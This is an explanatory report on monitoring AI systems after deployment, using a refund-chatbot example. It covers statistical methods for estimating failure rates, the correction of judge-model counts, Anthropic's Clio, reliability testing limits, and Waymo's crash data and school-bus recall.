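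Routine review catches problems that alarms miss. In a hospital example from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), senior clinicians and safety staff meet weekly or monthly, and also after an incident, a sudden change in performance or a software update. They look at error patterns, IT tickets, how long staff take to process the AI's output, and clusters of cases in which clinicians overrode it. The shop can use its employees' corrections in a similar way. A sudden fall in corrections may mean better drafts or less careful employees, and the shop can only find out which by checking a sample of approved drafts.

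### Standards, cost and incentives

None of these steps is technically difficult for a refund chatbot, but many deployers don't take them. The position paper *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for surveillance after deployment. It describes existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive.

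The NIST study offers several explanations. Practitioners lack trusted standards, and some said it was often unclear what to monitor. A general standard would be of limited help because the right measures depend on the use. Payment accuracy, for example, is central for the shop but irrelevant to a chatbot that explains train timetables.

Information is also split between companies. The developer learns which refunds were wrong only if the shop tells it, and the shop can't see how the developer trained or changed the model. Public databases of AI incidents each use their own criteria, and participants didn't know where to report bad model behaviour, as opposed to ordinary security flaws. A fault that affects fifty shops using the same model may therefore look like fifty small local problems.

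Participants also mentioned the costs of computing and human reviewers, and the difficulty of hiring people who know what to look for. They singled out long agent tasks as expensive to monitor. Customers may not pay extra for monitoring, and competition rewards fast releases. Companies also have reasons to keep incidents quiet, including legal exposure. A deployer can avoid having to explain a high failure rate by never sampling its conversations, and this incentive is part of the argument for legal duties to monitor.

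### Studying use without reading conversations

Logs detailed enough to establish ground truth also contain a lot of personal data. The shop can mask card numbers, limit who may read transcripts and delete them after a fixed period. But it must keep the order number in its working copy because reviewers need it to check the refund. Rao and colleagues note that contracts and privacy law can also prevent a deployer from passing logs to the developer.

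Developers of general assistants face the same problem with millions of conversations a day. To address this, Anthropic built Clio, a tool that analyses conversations with its Claude models without showing them to analysts. A model first extracts attributes of each conversation, such as its topic (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). Software then groups similar conversations, and a model writes a title and summary for each group and arranges the groups in a hierarchy.

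Clio protects privacy at four points. The model is instructed to leave out private details when it summarises a conversation, and again when it summarises a group. Clio then discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. Finally, a model checks the summaries and removes groups that still contain private information. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private data in the final groups. They don't offer a mathematical guarantee of privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how private information might be extracted from Clio's output, which is a reason to treat even the summaries as sensitive.

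Clio costs only an estimated $48.81 per 100,000 conversations. On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, it identified the right broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. This figure measures how accurately Clio sorts conversations by topic, not whether Claude's answers were right. A developer can use Clio to learn what people use a system for, which helps define the operating conditions, but not how often the system fails them. Clio also discards small groups to protect privacy, which can hide a rare, severe failure.

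One monitor can help to check another. In Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the Clio tool and the company's existing safety classifiers both rated how concerning groups of conversations were, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.71. Where the two disagreed, staff found harmful conversations that the classifiers had missed and harmless ones that they had flagged, such as job seekers asking for help with their CVs.

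Anthropic has since used the tool for research on the economy, starting with *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), which matched conversations to a standard list of occupational tasks. In August 2026 it renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and reported on a pilot in which outside groups each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations (*enabling independent research*, 2026). The groups were from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and they saw only categories and percentages. The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning ones that affect others or are hard to undo.

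The pilot also showed that the results depend on how a researcher words the question that Claude answers about each conversation. A badly worded question produces misleading categories, and such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. The researchers practised on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there failed on Claude's traffic, which is less casual. Imperial College London audited the privacy of the released data. Anthropic found the programme slow and costly to run, and has not yet decided how far to expand it.

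Little of this helps the shop directly. Tamkin and colleagues excluded business customers from their published results, including every company that builds its own product on Claude. For the shop's narrow purpose, a few hundred carefully protected transcripts are more useful than a map of a million topics, because the shop knows what each customer bought and can check whether the refund was right.

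### Evidence that monitoring works

There is little published evidence on how well monitoring tools work in live use. Of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, 78 present a monitoring method or tool. Forty-five of these include no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine report tests in live use. Forty-two of the 45 unevaluated sources come from outside the academic literature, many of them vendors' websites. A review limited to journals would show a higher share of evaluated methods and tools, but a deployer choosing a tool will mostly read the websites.

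Many vendors report how widely customers use their products. Superwise, for example, says it has monitored more than 10 billion model outputs, but that figure doesn't show how many failures it caught. Sentry reports that its tool speeds up incident resolution by 20–30%, but Naveed and colleagues class this among the claims without a formal evaluation. The evidence is weakest for generative AI, where 33 of 50 sources are tool websites.

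The researchers who ran tests mostly measured technical performance, such as how accurately a monitor detected a known fault or how much delay it added. They seldom measured whether staff made better decisions or whether the business or its customers benefited. Detecting a fault is also easier than finding which component caused it, which was the problem sources reported most often (31 of the 94). None of the sources monitored a whole system from incoming data to business results.

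Checking a random sample against order records will find wrong refunds, even if no one has published a trial of the method. It is unproven that a given monitoring product will find them, or that the shop will then fix the cause. Naveed and colleagues recommend testing monitors by introducing faults on purpose, which the shop can do in a copy of its system. It could put last year's returns policy back in the folder, make the payment tool time out, and record how long the employee on call takes to find out what is wrong.

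## Estimating a failure rate from records of use

Suppose the shop's staff read 1,000 randomly chosen refund conversations, check them against the order records and find 20 failures. The estimated failure rate is 2%. Another 1,000 conversations from the same weeks might have contained 14 failures or 27, so the shop should report a range along with the estimate.

### The interval around an estimate

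The usual range is a 95% confidence interval. If the shop drew many such samples and worked out an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The simplest method uses the standard error, which measures how much a sample's rate typically varies by chance. In this case, the standard error is the square root of 0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000, or about 0.44 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of 2% gives a range of 1.1% to 2.9%. This range is slightly off because the method ignores the fact that samples vary more when the true rate is 3% than when it is 1%. Wilson's method, which most statistical software offers, accounts for this and gives about 1.3% to 3.1%.

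In the invented example of the shop, the claimed failure rate of 0.4% came from 8 failures in 2,000 conversations, which gives an interval of 0.2% to 0.8%. The true rate might be anywhere from one refund conversation in 500 to one in 125.

The relative precision depends mostly on how many failures the staff find. To estimate a rate to within a fifth of its value, they need about (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 failures. The less often a chatbot fails, the more conversations they have to read to find that many. At a failure rate of 2% they need to read about 4,800 conversations, and at 0.4% about 24,000, which would take 2,400 hours at six minutes each.

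The interval covers only the random variation in which conversations were sampled. It doesn't allow for reviewers who mark conversations wrongly, or for customers who behave differently next month.

### No failures: the rule of three

If staff read 1,000 conversations and find no failures, the estimate is 0%, but the true rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent conversations contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

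(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. With 1,000 clean conversations, the limit is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. To claim a rate under 1 in 10,000, the shop needs 3/0.0001, or about 30,000, conversations without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000.

A chatbot must be much more reliable than the claim to have a good chance of passing this test. One that fails an average of once in 20,000 conversations meets the target, but has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 without a failure. A shop would defeat the purpose of the test if it restarted the count after each failure and reported the first clean run. A chatbot that fails an average of once in 10,000 conversations has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt, but about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

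### How many miles without a death

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, applies this calculation to self-driving cars. Crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a self-driving fleet would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

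A fleet that drives that far will probably have some deaths, even if it is as safe as human drivers. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the miles needed to measure a fleet's rate to within 20%, and to show that the rate is 20% lower than the human rate.

| Miles needed, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show the rate is no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
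| To measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show the rate is 20% lower, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 11 billion miles falls to about 5 billion if the chance of detecting a real 20% improvement is only 50%, and rises to 215 billion for an improvement of 5%. The human death rate has also fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, and police records miss many injuries and crashes. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't use test driving to prove safety in terms of deaths before they put cars on sale. Injuries and crashes require far fewer miles, and robotaxi fleets in commercial service now cover those distances.

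*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and two companies used the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection doesn't apply to the 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock calculated without that distribution. It also matters little for the 5 billion miles, where the expected number of deaths is about 43. But for a fleet with half the human death rate, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives about 500 million miles and fewer than three expected deaths, so the normal approximation is poor.

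### Why testing alone can't show very high reliability

Engineers met this problem in aircraft software long before self-driving cars. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, or over a million years. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see one fail.

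Testers also repair faults as they find them, and Butler and Finelli tried extrapolating from the improvement. They used data from an earlier experiment in which one program's failure probability fell with each fault removed. On the fitted trend, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. The faults that cause failures most often turn up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it helps less.

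Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with a different argument. They showed that if an observer starts with no beliefs about a program and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program therefore has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000, and an even chance of surviving a billion hours requires first observing a billion hours without a failure.

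Other kinds of evidence give limited help. If all n systems built with a development method have met their targets, similar reasoning gives the next one an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of doing so. After twenty successes, the next system still has a 1 in 22 chance of missing its target. Separately written versions of a program can check one another, but they tend to fail on the same hard inputs. A mathematical proof applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, which may be inaccurate. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining such evidence supports stronger claims, but not strong enough for the most demanding systems.

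One of several replies is that few systems need a failure rate as low as one in a billion. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini agree that this is possible for modest targets. The software in the main protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor only had to meet a target of no more than one failure in 1,000 demands, because a separate hard-wired system backed it up. Testers eventually demonstrated that figure, which by the rule of three takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

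Daniels and Tudor, in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reject statistical claims for software much more broadly. They point to nearly 30 years of good service from aircraft software written to the industry's standard. In *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (2022), Littlewood and Strigini answer that citing 30 years of experience is itself a statistical argument without the numbers. They accept that flight software may have reached extreme reliability, as its service record suggests, but say that nobody could have shown this before the aircraft flew.

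Faster computers have weakened the argument a little. Butler and Finelli already allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to 1.3 years. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that simulated testing on a huge scale has become feasible, but the main doubt is then whether the software that marks each test is right. The shop has the same difficulty, because it could simulate a million refund conversations but would still need a person or a program to mark them correctly.

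The most direct reply to the RAND figures is to take into account what engineers know before the road test. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020) suppose that a developer is 90% confident, before any road testing, that its cars are at least 100 times safer than human drivers. That is odds of 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, so the road test only has to improve the odds by a factor of about 2.1. In the worst case consistent with the developer's belief, cars that miss the goal are barely more dangerous than human drivers, and 69 million miles without a death are enough to reach 95% confidence. If the developer starts with only 10% confidence, the odds have to improve by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles without a death, well above RAND's 275 million.

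The figure of 69 million miles depends entirely on the basis for the 90% prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety systems, such as one that brings the car to a stop, which engineers can verify without relying on machine learning. They admit that nobody yet knows how to justify prior confidence strong enough for the reliability levels people want. A death also increases the required mileage more under their method. To support a claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, a developer with the same 90% confidence needs 3.9 billion miles.

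The refund chatbot has a similar safety system, software that keeps an account locked until the identity check succeeds. Testing that lock directly takes much less work than reading 30,000 conversations and gives a more convincing result.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge model

Staff can correct a judge model's count of failures if they have measured its sensitivity (the share of failures it flags) and its specificity (the share of good conversations it passes).

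Suppose the judge flags 6% of conversations, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%. If the true failure rate is r, the flags consist of 80% of the failures and 3% of the good conversations:

0.06 = 0.80 × r + 0.03 × (1 − r)

Solving for r gives

r = (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.77 ≈ 3.9%

In 10,000 conversations there would be about 390 failures. The judge would flag 312 of them, miss 78, and wrongly flag 288 good conversations, for a total of 600 flags. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation for judge models.

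The 80% and 97% are estimates too. Suppose the shop measured the first on 100 known failures and the second on 200 known good conversations, and the judge has marked 60,000 conversations. Treating both percentages as exact gives an interval of 3.6% to 4.1%. Including their uncertainty widens it to roughly 0.9% to 6.9%. Nearly all of the extra width comes from uncertainty in the specificity, because good conversations are so common that a small change in the false-alarm rate changes the estimate a lot. If the true specificity were 94%, false alarms alone would account for all the flags. With 2,000 good conversations instead of 200, the interval narrows to about 2.9% to 4.9%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a way to divide human marking between failures and good cases that shortens the interval.

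The formula is unreliable when the judge is weak. Its denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is zero for a judge that flags good and bad conversations equally often. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the result becomes unstable as the denominator shrinks. The estimate can also be negative, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out for medical tests. If the judge flagged 2% of conversations, less than its 3% false-alarm rate, the formula would give −1.3%. Either chance produced the low number of flags, or the judge's false-alarm rate is lower than the staff think.

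A judge that flags nothing is worse, because no correction can turn a reported rate of zero into a true one. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge model that monitored agents carrying out transactions for customers, a job close to the chatbot's. The judge recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns, and in one batch it reported a failure rate of 0%. Only human marking can show whether that batch had no failures or the judge missed them.

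Error rates measured on one set of cases may also not hold on another. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) compared two experimental conditions with an automatic scorer, and took the scorer's error rates from a separate audit of 288 cases. After accounting for uncertainty in those rates, the difference between the conditions ranged from −0.146 to +0.197, so either condition could have been higher. Auditing more cases would have narrowed the range, but the result would still have depended on the assumption that the scorer errs as often on the experimental cases as on the audited ones.

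### A few human marks and many machine marks

The shop can avoid that assumption by having staff mark a random sample of the same conversations that the judge marks. Suppose they mark 1,000 of the 60,000 and find 39 failures. These marks alone give an estimated failure rate of 3.9%, plus or minus 1.2 percentage points. The judge flagged 6% of all the conversations but only 5% of those 1,000, so the sample probably has a slightly lower failure rate than the full set, and the estimate should be raised.

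A method called PPI++, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes, makes this adjustment:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in the sample)

The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's marks follow the human ones. If the two are unrelated, λ is zero and the judge's marks don't affect the estimate. For a judge with the error rates above, the best weight is about 0.5, so the estimate is 3.9% + 0.5 × 1%, or 4.4%. The margin falls from 1.2 points to about 0.9, the same reduction as if staff had read roughly 650 more conversations.

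If the shop used the same 1,000 marks only to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the earlier formula would give a margin of about 1.5 points, which is wider than if the shop had ignored the judge. The earlier formula is more useful when the human marks come from another period or another chatbot, provided the judge's error rates are the same there.

Other methods use the same inputs. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes one that puts limits on how bad the judge can be. It also describes an estimator that replaces each of the judge's marks with the average human mark for cases the judge marked the same way, then uses the human sample to correct the remaining error. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, an estimator of this type gives practically the same results as PPI++ in large samples when the marks are pass or fail.

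None of this helps much when failures are rare, because then most of the judge's flags are false alarms. At a failure rate of 0.4%, adding the same judge's marks to the human sample would narrow the interval by only about 4%.

### Clustered failures

The intervals so far assume that failures are independent. This is roughly true for a reactor's protection system that has to act once a year, but a chatbot's failures often come in clusters because they share a cause, such as an outdated returns policy.

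Suppose the 20 failures in 1,000 conversations came from ten weekly samples of 100, with 1, 2, 0, 1, 8, 3, 1, 2, 1 and 1 failures. At a constant rate, each week would have about 2. To measure the extra variation, take the difference between each week's actual and expected number of failures, square it and divide by the expected number. Then add up the ten results and divide by 9, one less than the number of weeks. The answer is close to 1 if the failures are independent. Here it is about 2.6, mostly because of the week with 8. The margin of error therefore grows by a factor of about 1.6, the square root of 2.6, and the simple interval of 1.1% to 2.9% becomes about 0.6% to 3.4%.

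Pan and colleagues show how this adjustment can affect a claim of improvement. Companies that test self-driving cars in California must report disengagements, occasions when a car leaves autonomous mode, often because the driver takes over. Pan and colleagues reanalysed 479 disengagements from December 2017 to November 2019, fitting a model in which each company's rate per mile changed steadily from month to month.

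Waymo's rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month, or 40% over two years. The estimated slope was −0.021, with a standard error of 0.011, so the fall was close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. But Waymo's monthly figures varied about twice as much as they would if the events were independent. Allowing for this raised the standard error to 0.016, which made the data consistent with anything from a fall of 5% a month to a rise of 1%. Waymo's cars may well have improved, but these records can't show it, and Pan and colleagues advise continued monitoring rather than reporting progress. The falls at Cruise (7% a month) and Pony AI (14%) remained clear after the same adjustment.

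The adjustment widens the interval but doesn't explain the clusters. A change of routes or cars could have caused them, and monthly totals don't show differences between individual vehicles.

Resampling can account for clustering and judge error together. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge model to decide whether pairs of comments on 82 scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs that people had labelled, the judge correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others. The researchers then drew 82 papers at random, allowing repeats and keeping each paper's pairs together. They also drew new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and applied the correction. They repeated this process 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The shop could do the same by resampling whole days of conversations.

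### Counts without exposure

The disengagement records also show how badly a count can mislead.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 |

Ranking the companies by number of disengagements would put Waymo last, even though it had the fewest per mile, because it drove about 2.7 million miles. Zoox had about a quarter as many disengagements in roughly 98,000 miles, so its rate was about seven times Waymo's.

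Even the rates don't show which company's cars are safest, because the companies may have tested on different roads and a cautious driver takes over more often than a relaxed one. Pan and colleagues note that disengagement records leave out dangerous driving in which nobody takes over. Zhao and colleagues add that a company judged on disengagements has a reason to reduce them in ways that don't make its cars safer.

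### Frequency and severity

In a failure rate, a refund that is $5 short and an exposed customer account each count as one failure. Pan and colleagues give a simple measure of risk, the probability of a failure times its average severity. A chatbot that fails in 2% of conversations at an average cost of $20 per failure has an expected cost of 40 cents per conversation, as does one that fails in 0.1% of conversations at an average cost of $400. A shop using the first chatbot might accept the losses as a cost of doing business, while a shop using the second should probably lower its refund limit.

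The average is unreliable when a few failures cause most of the harm, which Pan and colleagues say is common with AI agents. Suppose all 20 failures in the shop's 1,000 conversations were wrong payments, averaging $40. The observed cost is 80 cents per conversation. No account was exposed, but by the rule of three, exposures could still occur in up to 0.3% of conversations, or 180 in 60,000. If the shop values the harm from each exposure at $5,000, exposures could cost up to $15 per conversation, almost twenty times the observed cost.

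The shop's figures for each severity level therefore need intervals, including an upper limit for levels where it found no failures. Pan and colleagues warn against adding collisions to disengagements without an explicit model of severity, because collisions are much rarer and do far more harm.

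## Failure rates measured in driving and medicine

The California disengagement records date from a period when most self-driving cars had a driver on board. Robotaxis now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, so researchers can calculate crash rates per mile by severity. Few other AI systems have failure rates this well documented, although most of the evidence is about one company.

### Waymo's crash rates

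Waymo belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its safety website, Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same places.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
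| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo or benchmark vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

Waymo's crash counts come from reports it must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, and they include crashes that were someone else's fault. The crash rates for human drivers come from police records and mileage data for the same counties. Waymo's analysts leave out freeways and give more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes.

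The figure for serious injuries rests on very few cases. Waymo reports 55 fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about 58 expected and 3 actual. A count of three has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%. The count may also be slightly low, because Waymo uses police reports to establish that an injury was serious and lists a crash as "unknown" until the report arrives. Waymo doesn't compare deaths separately because, it says, it has too few miles. That fits Kalra and Paddock's estimate that measuring a death rate takes billions of miles.

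Nearly half of the reduction in injury crashes comes from intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 crashes with other vehicles, compared with an expected 404. They had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. The percentage reduction is much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169.

The choice of unit can change these comparisons by almost a factor of two. In 2022 the national rate per million miles was 1.9 police-reported crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the right comparison is with crashed vehicles. Using 1.9 would make its fleet look much worse than it is.

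### Evidence from journals and insurers

Waymo's researchers published the method behind the website in peer-reviewed journals. They found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes over the first 7.1 million driverless miles, according to Jang's summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). A later paper covered 56.7 million miles and found 79% fewer injury crashes, the company told Claims Journal (*Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds*, 2026).

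The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers using liability claims instead of crash reports. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property damage claims and no injury claims. Over 25 million miles, they had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. The reductions were only slightly smaller, at 86% and 90%, in a comparison with people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment.

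The most independent study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal records on automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They discarded about a quarter of these because the car was off the public road, a person was driving, or the event, such as running over small debris, didn't count as a crash.

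They then read the other 736 descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. For 159 of them (22%) the answer was yes or maybe, and 64 of those involved a Waymo car without a driver. Over about 50 million miles, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers on similar roads in the same areas and years. Waymo's rate is 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes is 81% lower.

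Teoh and colleagues accept that judging what a reasonable person would report is subjective. At least two of the three raters had to agree, or all three settled the case by discussion. They could also compare their answers with the federal records, which mention the police in 16% of the crashes they marked "no", 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 68% of the "yes" crashes.

The evidence is weaker for individual cities and crash types because each includes fewer crashes. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin, where it had only two such crashes. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, but this was based on three crashes, and the interval runs from 62% lower to almost four times as high. Waymo's own later figures, which cover over five times the mileage, show 9 injury crashes with cyclists, compared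 with 65 expected.

### Disputes about the comparison

Waymo's staff wrote the main journal papers, and even the IIHS study relies on the company for mileage and crash descriptions. Waymo responds that journals have reviewed its methods, that anyone can recompute the results from public crash reports and the data it offers for download, and that NHTSA can act against companies that fail to report. These points are a fair defense of the calculations, but they don't establish whether a company's account of a crash is complete.

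Jang used a language model to sort the companies' crash descriptions by crash type, and found signs that the descriptions are often incomplete. In 26 crashes, the record of where the vehicles touched showed that the automated car had struck the other one, but the model identified only 7 of these from the descriptions. Of 512 crashes where the report form named a police agency, 237 had descriptions that didn't mention the police. Companies had also redacted parts of nearly all the descriptions that the IIHS team read, and some of them entirely.

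Comparisons with human drivers are also disputed because people leave many crashes unreported. Until June 2025, robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact, and 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects involved speed changes of less than 1 mph. Human drivers fail to report about half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries, so Waymo adjusts the human injury rate for under-reporting. This raises the human rate from about 2.6 to 3.77 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction from 74% to 82%. The adjustment is a national estimate, and Waymo admits that it may not suit every city. Waymo's airbag figures also show an 82% reduction without any such adjustment, so under-reporting can't explain most of the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

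Location can affect a human benchmark more than unreported crashes do. In San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS calculated 1.27. Allowing for unreported crashes would raise the IIHS figure only to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, since the IIHS team averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo gives most weight to the dense districts where its cars operate. In Phoenix, the same allowance raises the IIHS figure from 1.33 to 1.95, which equals Waymo's benchmark.

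Waymo's weighting is reasonable, because a car that drives mostly downtown should be compared with other cars downtown. But its 90% reduction in San Francisco depends heavily on the weighting. Against the lower benchmark, Teoh and colleagues' rates imply a reduction of about 76%, based on only about five Waymo crashes. Neither team could adjust for the time of day. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, which could mean that robotaxis do more of their driving at night.

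Many robotaxis are also empty when they crash, so they have no occupants to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. In the crashes Jang compared, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. Counting only robotaxis with passengers raises the 28% to 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large. This answers the concern well for how often the cars crash, but less well for how many people get hurt. Teoh and colleagues add that having fewer people at risk may be a real benefit, unless robotaxis increase traffic.

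The average crash rate for human drivers includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues warn that beating this average doesn't make a fleet "safe". Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles such people drive.

### What other robotaxi companies disclose

Nobody can make the same comparison for Waymo's competitors, because they have to report crashes but not miles, and as of July 2026 they had published little or no mileage data. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise up to the end of 2024, 10 for Zoox and 10 for all other companies except Waymo.

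Cruise had 41 of its 50 crashes in driverless operation, nearly all in 2023. It stopped driverless service that October, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Even a list of its crashes can't be compared with Waymo's, because the two companies filled in the federal form differently. Waymo entered "none" for the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. When Jang selected the crashes from 2021 to 2024 with "none" in that field, 455 of the 456 were Waymo's.

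Because mileage data are missing, Jang compares types of crash. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path each make up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. In the more severe front-to-rear crashes, driverless cars were the striking vehicle only about an eighth as often as they were the one struck, while for human drivers the two are equal. That ratio stayed low when Waymo's crashes were excluded, though few cases remained. The comparison is useful evidence about how these cars crash, but it can't show whether Zoox's cars crash more or less often than Waymo's.

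IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA in April to require every company to report monthly mileage by location. It also asked for a single record for each crash, a ban on redacting whole descriptions, and a clear distinction between a remote worker who steers the car and one who only advises it.

### One fault in 3,067 cars

Waymo's crash rates pool every version of its software. The company defends this as normal practice in vehicle safety research and says that splitting the miles by version would leave too little data on each. But a new release can introduce a fault into every car at once, and the resulting crashes will barely change an average over several years.

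A software release dated 20 August 2025 introduced a fault in Waymo's cars, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had designed the cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles such as buses, and the release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new release, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. All 3,067 cars with the release had the fault.

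The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, its engineers found the cause in October, and the cars received a fix between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, so the fault did not raise any of the crash rates above, even though a child could have been crossing each time.

Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The Austin school district, whose buses carry cameras, had counted 19 illegal passes by late November. In a letter on file with NHTSA, the district complained that five of them came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those five cars may not have received the update yet. In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still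 in the road.

The problem continued after the update. Education Week (2026) reported that Austin's count had reached 23 by January, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) began its own inquiry. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case from 12 January. An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The software had handled the bus correctly until then, but the assistant is part of the deployed system, so the system still failed, and a software update alone might not prevent a repeat.

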